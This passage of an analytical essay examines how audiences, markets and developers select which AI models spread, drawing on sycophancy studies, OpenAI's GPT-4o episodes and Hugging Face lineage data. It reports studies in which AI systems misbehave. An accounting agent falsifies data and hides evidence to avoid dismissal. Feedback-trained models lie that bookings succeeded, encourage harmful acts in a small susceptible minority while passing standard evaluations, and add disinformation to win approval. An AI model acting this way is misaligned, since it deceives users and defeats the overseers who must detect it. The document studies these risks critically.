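An agent can also behave differently under pressure without any change in its instructions. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a small world where they had to gather food to stay alive, and varied how much food they used up each turn. Trades rose from 11 or 12 at the lowest level of need to 29 at a medium level, then fell to 8 at the highest. He concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, but the harshest game lasted only 20 turns instead of 60, so trades per turn were nearly as high there (0.40) as at the peak (0.48). Nearly every level was also tested in only one game.

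Agents' deaths in that world didn't select for particular behaviours, because the same model made every agent's decisions and no strategy carried over from one game to the next. In one additional run, agents could reproduce, but their offspring inherited attributes such as strength and speed, not behaviour. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes a similar reaction in a single agent that manages a company's finances. The agent does its work properly under normal conditions, but it may manipulate data and hide the evidence when further losses would lead to its dismissal.

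Moving an agent to a different setting would help distinguish these processes. The accounting agent behaves properly when it isn't threatened with dismissal. An agent from the token market would still have an instruction to stay silent if tokens became free, because it inherited that instruction in its prompt. A bidder that has rewritten its instructions would also keep its new habits, but they came from its own reasoning, and better guidance for that reasoning can change them. Correcting one agent in the token market would achieve little while the payment rule stayed the same.

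### What toy markets can't show

The arithmetic experiment shows what follows from a payment rule, but not which rules real markets apply. A customer who got nine wrong answers out of ten would normally leave, but agents in the token market couldn't lose customers. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this, and expect the problem mainly where buyers can't check the work or don't bother. The cost of tokens, however, is real for most companies that use AI. Whether it lowers quality in practice depends on how often somebody checks the work, which we can't learn from a simulated market.

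The 25 rounds do not correspond to any number of months. The researchers ran a pilot to adjust the mutation instruction, number of rounds and population size, and they chose five-digit numbers so that accuracy could rise or fall. Retraining a model takes far longer and costs much more than rewriting a prompt, which takes seconds, so traits in the weights may spread much more slowly or respond differently to selection. The arithmetic experiment also used only one model and one type of task, and length and accuracy might separate more easily in another model.

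Real users copy their most profitable peers less freely than simulated users do. Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the difficulty of switching, which would slow the spread of selfish assistants. They also leave out reputation and communication, which might prevent it.

Researchers set the rules for all of these populations, and no agent could start copies of itself or avoid removal. The experiments are therefore breeder scenarios, even where the results surprised the researchers. They can show that a carelessly chosen criterion of success quickly produces bad agents, but they don't test whether AI systems outside human control would evolve to resist human control.

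## Experiments in which users, audiences or other AI systems do the choosing

In the arithmetic market, the researchers set the penalty for a wrong answer and the penalty for each word. Commercial chatbots usually face a looser rule, in which the developer trains the next version on the answers that people liked. This selects for anything that wins approval, including features that readers never noticed or would object to on reflection. Researchers can measure this effect by letting an audience choose between messages, training a model on the winners and checking what else has changed.

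### Winning customers, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, election campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social-media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

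GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters with different biographies. Each character read two competing messages, wrote down its thoughts and picked one message. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce the message that most characters preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and the losing message is discarded. The audience thus selects among messages, and the model inherits the winning ones through training. The other method, text feedback, also teaches the model to predict what the characters thought of both messages.

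The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its original version minus 50%, in percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of messages that contained each kind of harm before and after training.

| Task | Harm | Qwen: gain | Qwen: harm | Llama: gain | Llama: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.5 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 5.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
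| Elections | Disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7 → 7.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7 → 29.9 | 4.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7 → 4.8 | 2.4 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6 → 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

After training, one pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. One post about a bombing in Quetta raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

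El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which makes the trade-off look larger and clearer than it was. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more pitches in 1,024. It also comes from a different training run than the sales figure. In the run where sales rose by 6.3 points, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts is much larger, from about 17 posts to 49.

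Training did not always increase harm. Llama's social-media posts contained less disinformation after training, whichever method El and Zou used. When they repeated the experiment with an audience of characters defined by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence instead of a biography, the trained models again won more often. Across the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, harm rose in 18 with the biographical audience and 13 with the demographic one. Misrepresentation and populism rose every time with both audiences, while encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell in three of four cases with the demographic audience. Which harms spread depended on the audience and on what each model already tended to write, so the experiment doesn't show that competition for approval always produces falsehood.

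GPT-4o judged the harm by comparing each message with its source. El and Zou checked its judgements against human ones on 20 messages for each type of harm. It was correct on 18 of the 20 for four types and on 16 for unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten harmful messages. Only about 1% of Qwen's sales pitches contained misrepresentation to begin with, and ten harmless messages of each type are too few to detect a false-alarm rate that low. The small changes in the sales pitches are therefore weaker evidence than the large change in Qwen's posts. Populism is also a debatable measure of harm because, as El and Zou accept, it can express what voters really feel.

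El and Zou tested one result on people by having them compare sales pitches from the original Llama model and the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. But they only read the pitches, whereas a customer who receives a watch case that isn't silicone can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims that a simulated audience can't detect. The pressure towards deception should therefore be strongest where people never find out they were deceived, as with most political claims and many health products.

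### Learning which users to mislead

A developer could also train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users. In each round, the researchers trained the model to make replies with a thumbs-up more likely and replies with a thumbs-down less likely, then collected ratings for the updated model.

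Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users tempted by drugs or violence gave better ratings to encouraging replies, and the model learned to encourage them. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family changed in similar ways.

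Not all real users would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users in the therapy setting susceptible. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

Even a small minority of susceptible users can be enough for training on approval to favour a model that treats them differently. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of sound advice. A model that always gives sound advice pleases 98% of users, and one that always gives encouragement pleases 2%. A model that tells the two groups apart pleases everyone, so training favours it, even though it gains only two percentage points over honest advice. An auditor who tried the model on 100 randomly chosen users would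 have a 13% chance of meeting no susceptible user and so missing the behaviour. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not reveal it, as the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored about the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on the safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. Filtering often helped, though no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. This resembles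 the antibiotic resistance that Müller and colleagues fear, except that the developers kept full control of copying.

The experiment used simulated users, and the researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the descriptions of the susceptible ones. The model still targeted them when the researchers removed the explicit statement that they were gullible, but real users may give weaker clues. The result shows that a minority too small to affect average ratings can still determine how a model treats that minority. To detect such treatment, a developer would have to test the model on the users it was trained on, or on people very like them.

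### How much approval favours flattery

Sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users or praises them when they need correction, is the best-studied trait that approval might spread. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues gave an influential account of its origin in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They described pairs of answers in Anthropic's preference data by 23 features and fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time. Other things being equal, people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, so training on their choices would reward agreement.

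But agreement is often right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated deserved from undeserved agreement in three datasets of human choices. Most often, the preferred answer and the other answer were equally agreeable. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on pairs of answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a margin of 8.6 points. The margin was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection of judgements by people in five countries.

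Averages hide how people respond when the user is wrong, which matters most here. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Human approval therefore doesn't always favour agreement. A company can weaken the pressure towards flattery by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge, as long as its customers don't then leave for a competitor that asks differently.

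Approval may also matter less to the origin of flattery than the 2023 account suggested. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) at successive stages of training. Before any preference training, models that had learned from example answers already scored at least 92% as high on three sycophancy tests as they did afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training text may be more to blame than users' preferences.

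Their results concern how one model becomes sycophantic, whereas selection concerns which models people keep using and developers build on. If every model starts out fairly sycophantic, users' choices can keep sycophancy common without having created it. A new model may also inherit what earlier users liked, before its own users rate it, if developers train it on example answers from assistants that are already popular. Tests on successive stages of one model can't separate that inheritance from the developers' own taste.

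When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, undeserved agreement with the user rose by about seven percentage points across 14 models. Products that store information about their users could therefore become more flattering without further training.

### What people like, want and benefit from

Experiments with people can compare an assistant's immediate appeal with its later effects. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions, although it had worsened their judgement.

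Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed their views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the affirming version. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

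In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, users of the affirming version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional wellbeing was no different. The researchers had chosen topics on which uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People preferred the affirming version when given the choice, but the trial found no measurable benefit from using it. Because the choice experiment and the trial involved different people, we don't know whether those who preferred affirmation were the ones it affected.

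The largest of these trials distinguishes liking an assistant from wanting more of it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version for four weeks of weekday conversations.

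In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points, so a developer who relied on first impressions would overestimate warmth's lasting appeal almost threefold. Attachment grew even as liking fell. Over the month, users of the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points. They did not find the assistant more helpful, and their emotional and social health did not measurably improve. About 23% of all participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less.

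However, people liked a moderately warm version best and the warmest version put them off, so selection for appeal would not keep making assistants warmer indefinitely. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had grown steadily warmer. The typical 2025 model was closest to the version that people found most appealing and became most attached to. Selection for appeal would produce this pattern, though deliberate design would too.

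People can also approve of an answer and regret it afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Some users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they could see regret only when a user expressed it in the same chat. The true rate could be much higher or lower than the examples suggest.

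### Four measures of user benefit

These experiments measure four things that people often lump together as what users want. Momentary approval is the rating a user gives or the choice they make right after an answer. Retention is whether the user is still using the assistant after a set period. Considered endorsement is whether the user would choose the assistant again after having time to reflect and knowing the results. Welfare is how the user's life goes, in health, money or relationships, compared with how it would have gone otherwise.

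Suppose two assistants help people in debt. Assistant A reassures users that their spending is understandable and that things will work out, while Assistant B makes them list every purchase and set a budget.

| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Higher ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval: answers with a thumbs-up | 85% | 60% | A |
| Retention: still using it after six months | 70% | 40% | A |
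| Considered endorsement: would choose it again after seeing a year's bank statements | 35% | 75% | B |
| Welfare: change in average debt over the year, compared with using neither | +£400 | −£900 | B |

Assistant B loses some users because they find it unpleasant and others because they have paid off their debts and no longer need it. A company that counts how many users remain after six months can't tell these groups apart, so selecting for retention penalises the assistant for both losses.

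Approval and retention can also differ, as the trial of warm and cold assistants suggests. Liking an assistant predicts that a user will rate it highly now, while wanting it predicts that the user will come back. The backlash from people who had come to depend on OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how strongly users can become attached. But none of these trials measured retention directly, as a company would. Participants stated their intentions or, in Kirk and colleagues' trial, could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, which 44% did.

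Considered endorsement isn't a perfect guide to welfare either, because an assistant can shape the evidence its user reflects on. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes what happens when a perfectly rational user receives examples picked to fit what they already believe. Someone who suspects a colleague of hostility might ask about the colleague's emails and hear only about the curt ones. Even if every example is true, the user grows more certain without getting closer to the truth. Asking that user a year later whether the advice was good would mostly measure how certain they had become. The bank statements in the debt example matter because they come from a source other than the assistant.

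The measures also become available at different times. A developer gets ratings within seconds and retention figures within weeks or months, but learning whether users are better off may take years and require a comparison group. A harm that takes two years to appear will be noticed only after two to eight more AI generations. Selection for user welfare is then possible only if developers keep older versions available or find an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome. Otherwise approval and retention will determine which models have successors, and both are vulnerable to Goodhart's law.

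### When the buyer is an AI system

People increasingly ask AI agents to compare products, suppliers or job applicants. Sellers then benefit from anything that sways the agent, whether or not it would sway the agent's owner. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) offered language models a choice between descriptions written by people and descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly chose the item with the machine-written description, both for consumer products and for scientific papers. The researchers also recorded people's choices to check whether the machine-written text was simply better, in which case people should prefer it too. They argue that the models' preference could give AI systems an unfair advantage and push human workers out of markets where AI agents make the decisions.

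The result raises the possibility that Hendrycks described, in which AI systems favour one another as relatives do. If so, a model should favour its own writing over that of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, detects no such preference. The models seem to prefer a certain kind of text, whichever model wrote it. That would give sellers a reason to have some model write their descriptions, but it wouldn't help any one lineage crowd out the rest. The reanalysis doesn't rule out a preference for a model's own writing, and models that learn to recognise their own style could still develop one.

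An AI buyer adds a step between the owner's benefit and the seller's reward. The owner may misjudge what would benefit them, and the agent may misjudge what the owner would choose. If each is right 90% of the time about a choice between two options, and their mistakes are unrelated, the final choice benefits the owner 82% of the time (both are right in 81% of cases, and two mistakes cancel out in another 1%). In the example from Lo and Zhao's model with no self-restoration, 82% was roughly the accuracy below which selection stopped favouring any help. But an agent can also correct its owner's mistakes. It can read every clause of a contract, and its judgment is less likely to worsen as it reads more product pages. If the owner asks it to look for lasting value rather than to imitate their own taste, delegation could bring what selection favours closer to what benefits the owner.

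Sellers can also rehearse a pitch on a million copies of the model their customers use, which they couldn't do with a million real customers. El and Zou point out that training against a simulated buyer is no longer an approximation when the real buyer is also a model. And because copies of a model respond alike, a phrase that misleads one of them may mislead every customer who relies on that model. Their experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the audience, so it already shows what an AI buyer can reward. In the one case they checked with people, the trained pitches won almost equally often with human and AI judges, so the two kinds of buyer don't always push sellers toward different pitches.

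*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online shop in which researchers randomly vary the page layout, product attributes and badges such as "Best Seller", then record what a shopping agent picks. If an agent's choice changes when a product moves to another part of the page, sellers will compete for the positions it favors, and a better product in the wrong place will lose sales. Researchers could use the same method to compare human-written and machine-written descriptions that give the same facts, which would show how much a seller gains from machine-written text.

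AI systems also choose between answers during training, when developers use one model to grade another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values rather than suppressing them raised undeserved agreement by about three percentage points, while values picked at random sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it. The effect is modest for values selected to produce it. The developer could also read and change the written instructions that caused it, whereas a human audience's reasons for preferring an answer are much harder to inspect.

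## What records of real use show about which models spread and which are withdrawn

Developers' reports, download counts and market data cover far more users than any experiment, but they are harder to interpret. One of the best-documented cases is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in ChatGPT, its chatbot, in May 2024. OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of the model within days of releasing that version. It later removed GPT-4o entirely, brought it back after protests and then removed it again.

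### An update that users liked in tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a model. Staff test many small training changes separately, then combine the promising ones. The model first learns from example answers written by people or by existing models. It then writes its own answers, which OpenAI scores on things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

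For the update of 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

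Before release, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's, and the group seemed to like it. The standard tests looked good too, though none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. After release, it changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

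Williams and colleagues had shown the same pressure in simulation, where training on ratings taught a model to please users at their expense. In OpenAI's case, approval influenced both the training and the decision to release. If ratings reward flattery during training, an A/B test that relies largely on ratings will reward it too, so the test couldn't catch the error made in training. The testers could catch it because they judged the model by a different standard.

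We can't tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI says it likely amplified the sycophancy. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the update several times, leaving out a different change each time, would separate the causes, but OpenAI reports no such runs.

The flattering version lasted less than a week, so people can withdraw a model in much less time than one AI generation. But the flattery was obvious to ordinary users, and the previous version was ready to go back into service. Neither condition would necessarily hold for a model that misled only the most susceptible 2% of its users, as one of Williams and colleagues' models did.

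### Whether attachment kept GPT-4o alive

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Announcing the final retirement, OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their work to another model, particularly work on creative ideas, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. By then, only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, and it left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI let business customers keep it until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, which are assistants that customers set up themselves, according to a separate notice (OpenAI, 2026).

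Users' protests very probably kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months, since OpenAI had already withdrawn the model and cited their feedback as the reason for restoring it. It is less clear how much attachment contributed, because OpenAI doesn't say how many users missed the model's warmth and how many had unfinished work. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o again, it also withdrew GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, and it mentions no comparable affection for them. Attachment may therefore explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but not how long the model stayed available.

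The 0.1% figure may also understate GPT-4o's appeal. If it refers to all users, the denominator includes people who had no access to the model. If 5% of users had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, and they had to pick it over a newer default. For every 100 million users, 0.1% is 100,000 people. A group that size can complain loudly enough to bring a product back, especially if its members pay, but it is a small market for a company that would rather maintain fewer models.

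GPT-4o stayed available for a while because people wanted to keep it, but its warmth lasted longer and spread further because developers deliberately built it into later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about three weeks before business customers lost access to GPT-4o.

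We don't know whether flattery came with the warmth as a correlated trait. Running the same sycophancy tests on GPT-4o and on its successors at each warmth setting would help answer this. Adjustable warmth makes the selection pressure harder to observe, because people who want a warmer assistant can change a setting instead of switching models. Their preference no longer affects which models survive.

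### Family trees of open models

Records of descent are better for open models, because developers who publish on Hugging Face can name the model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses these records to build family trees from a collection of 1.86 million models. A typical tree starts with a base model from a large developer. Its children may be fine-tuned versions, which have had further training, or compressed copies that run on cheaper hardware. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, is the root of a family of 147 models over five generations. Only two of the base model's 18 children have children of their own.

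Fine-tuned models are very unevenly distributed among their parent models. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, and 119.8 million pairs of siblings. If every parent had ten children, that many links would produce only about 860,000 sibling pairs. The average fine-tuned model therefore has about 1,250 siblings, so a few parents must have a very large number of children.

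Most lines of descent are also short. By the same counts, about 21% of fine-tuned models have a recorded grandparent and about 6% have a great-grandparent, although a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. Short lines limit how much selection among outside developers can improve models, because cumulative improvement needs many rounds in the same line. Longer lines probably exist inside the companies that make base models. The trees leave out much of this inheritance, because a company that trains a new base model from scratch records no parent for it, even if it reuses the old data and methods.

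Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata (labels such as licence, language and task) to find out what children inherit. Members of a family resembled one another more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child changed a random 10% of its parent's traits, it would share 90% with its parent and only about 81% with a sibling. The children must therefore be changing in similar directions.

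| Trait | Change from parent to child |
|---|---|
| Licence | Differs in 15% of pairs, usually moving from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive or share-alike ones |
| Task | Differs in 23% of pairs, often moving from basic processing towards generating or classifying content |
| Languages | Fewer languages, with a strong drift towards English |
| Documentation | About half as long on average, and more often generated automatically |

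Developers sometimes release a modified model under a different licence, which may breach the original model's terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the licence too, yet models derived from Gemma often carry licences without that condition. Laufer and colleagues infer that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement.

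They interpret these drifts as responses to pressures from the market or the developer community. In the Price equation, however, a change between parent and child counts as transmission, not selection. Licences could become steadily more permissive even if permissively licensed models had no more children than restricted ones. Showing selection would require comparing how many children permissive and restrictive models of similar size, age and quality have. Some of the drift may not be deliberate, because many developers use the same software, which can fill in the same labels for all of them.

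Researchers also can't tell from licences and language tags whether a model flatters or deceives people. They could give the same behavioural tests to a few thousand parent and child models from these trees to see whether flattery and deception pass from parent to child, and whether models that flatter or deceive have more descendants.

### Downloads, descendants and actual use

A small minority of models gets about half of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads, while the top 200 have 49.6% of the total. That share may be too high for 200 models, because *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure for the 2,875 models that were in the weekly top 200 at some point between 2020 and 2025. This larger group is still only about 0.15% of all models. theCUBE Research reports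 that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads by August 2026, but it may have counted differently, so its figure doesn't establish that concentration had increased.

The leading model families can change quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 prominent open language models. Models from the French company Mistral were the basis for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta's Llama family was the basis for 44% in August 2024. By February 2026, the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, had risen to 69% from 1% two years earlier, and Llama had fallen to 11%.

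But the leader depends on what is counted. Lambert and Brand also give figures for each month's ten most-used open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models.

| Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads by March 2026 | Qwen, 942 million | Llama, 476 million |
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen, 69% | Llama, 11% |
| Share of text processed on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek, 31% | Xiaomi, 27% |

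Llama's share of use on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, meaning that none of its models were still in the top ten. But people kept downloading the old versions and building on them. A model family can lose most of its users on one service and still be a common base for new models. It can also gain users without many downloads, as Xiaomi's did when it went from nothing to 27% of use within two months of a release.

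Cost explains part of the difference. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) are cheap to run, and they account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models of six rival companies combined. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47% of downloads. Developers who want a model that runs on a laptop are choosing different lineages from those who want the most capable open model.

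Downloads are also split across tasks. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined closely, image generation accounted for 23% of downloads in 2025, sorting or indexing text for another 23%, and text generation for only 20%. A study of chatbots alone would therefore miss most of what people download.

Downloads and OpenRouter figures are both imperfect measures of use. A bank might download a model once and use it for millions of customers, while an automated test might download another model every night and never use it. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests routinely download an old Meta model called OPT-125M. To reduce this problem, they count downloads only in the first year of a model's life. They consider OpenRouter unreliable because its users and models are a narrow sample. Lambert and Brand find that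 their measures agree on the broad trend. The measures do agree on the shift from American to Chinese models, but they differ on which Chinese family leads.

Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who choose open models usually want the best one. That is plausible, but other things matter too. Lambert and Brand also compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After six months, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as the tenth-ranked model in its size group, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below the tenth-ranked model in its own group throughout the period they checked. OpenAI's reputation may have helped, and so may GPT-OSS 120B being much smaller than DeepSeek V3.2 and needing less hardware.

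Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Users probably didn't intend to favor secrecy, but if the most capable models come from companies that don't disclose their data, choosing models for their capability also selects for secrecy as a correlated trait.

Which models ordinary users can easily run also depends on intermediaries. Groups that compress and repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If these groups prefer models that compress well, those models will spread further, whatever their other merits.

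### Statistical resemblance to living things

Spiro (2026) argues in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* that AI designs evolve with the same statistical patterns as organisms. He collected 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system and measure its performance. Of the 568 that removed a whole part, 68% made performance worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. Mutations in living things are also more often harmful than helpful. After he rescales the distributions to the same average and spread, the one for AI systems has a shape close to those for mutations in fruit flies and yeast.

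He also reports that the number of named architectures rose along an S-shaped curve from 2012 to 2024, as the number of species can when a group enters a new environment. He says that 14 features, such as attention (a way for a model to weigh some parts of its input more than others), each appeared independently at least three times, much as eyes did in animals.

The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. Spiro had data on individual mutations for only two of the organisms, so he generated most of the biological distributions from published summaries. Claude extracted 795 of the 935 AI results from papers, and Spiro gathered the other 140 by hand. None of those 140 showed an improvement, so the 13% improvement rate, which he takes to measure the advantage of deliberate design over blind mutation, comes entirely from the results Claude extracted.

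Published ablations are also a biased sample, because researchers often run them to show that each part of a new system is useful. Spiro acknowledges that published work may over-represent successful designs, and that removing parts from any complex machine might produce a similar distribution. He thinks the three parallels together are harder to explain away. But he also concedes that AI researchers read one another's papers, so their inventions are far less independent than those of separate animal lineages.

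The main difficulty in explaining which models spread is that he uses "fitness" to mean performance. An ablation can show that a system performs worse without a certain part, but not whether a model with that part gains more users or successors. Someone could test the link between performance and spread by checking whether later models keep the parts whose removal hurt performance most. Even if the resemblance to living things is real, it doesn't show which traits buyers or developers favour.

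### How long the best model stays best

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the typical leader has lasted about seven weeks.

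Some of these changes may be measurement error. Epoch AI finds that the best score has been rising by about 14 points a year, or roughly two points in seven weeks. The 90% uncertainty ranges for four leaders between September 2024 and April 2025 are about three to five points wide. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead, it scored two points more than o1, and their ranges overlap. The long-run rise is much too large to be an error, but it isn't always certain which model was ahead in a given month.

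A seven-week lead is shorter than Lo and Zhao's shortest AI generation, so a company will usually lose the lead before it can build a successor to the winning model. It can still continue from second or fifth place if it has enough income or patient investors. If only leaders could continue, most companies would have stopped building models by now. Selection for the top score is therefore weaker than the frequent changes of leader suggest, and reliability, price or existing contracts may have more effect on which companies last.

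Revenue also gives some users more influence than others. Suppose one company has a million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, for a total of $240 million a year, and another has a thousand corporate customers who each pay $500,000 a year, for a total of $500 million. The second company has a thousandth as many customers but can put about twice as much money into its next model, so what those customers want will shape more of the AI that follows. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers, which fits this pattern.

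Downloads of an open model normally bring its developer no money. Qwen's 942 million downloads give it many descendants, but Alibaba's willingness to pay for the next base model depends on what it gains in other ways, such as cloud computing sales. A lineage can therefore have many copies without the resources for a successor, or the reverse.

### Choosing the best of ten private versions

Companies also select among versions that the public never sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the voting site Chatbot Arena had let some developers test several unreleased models and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

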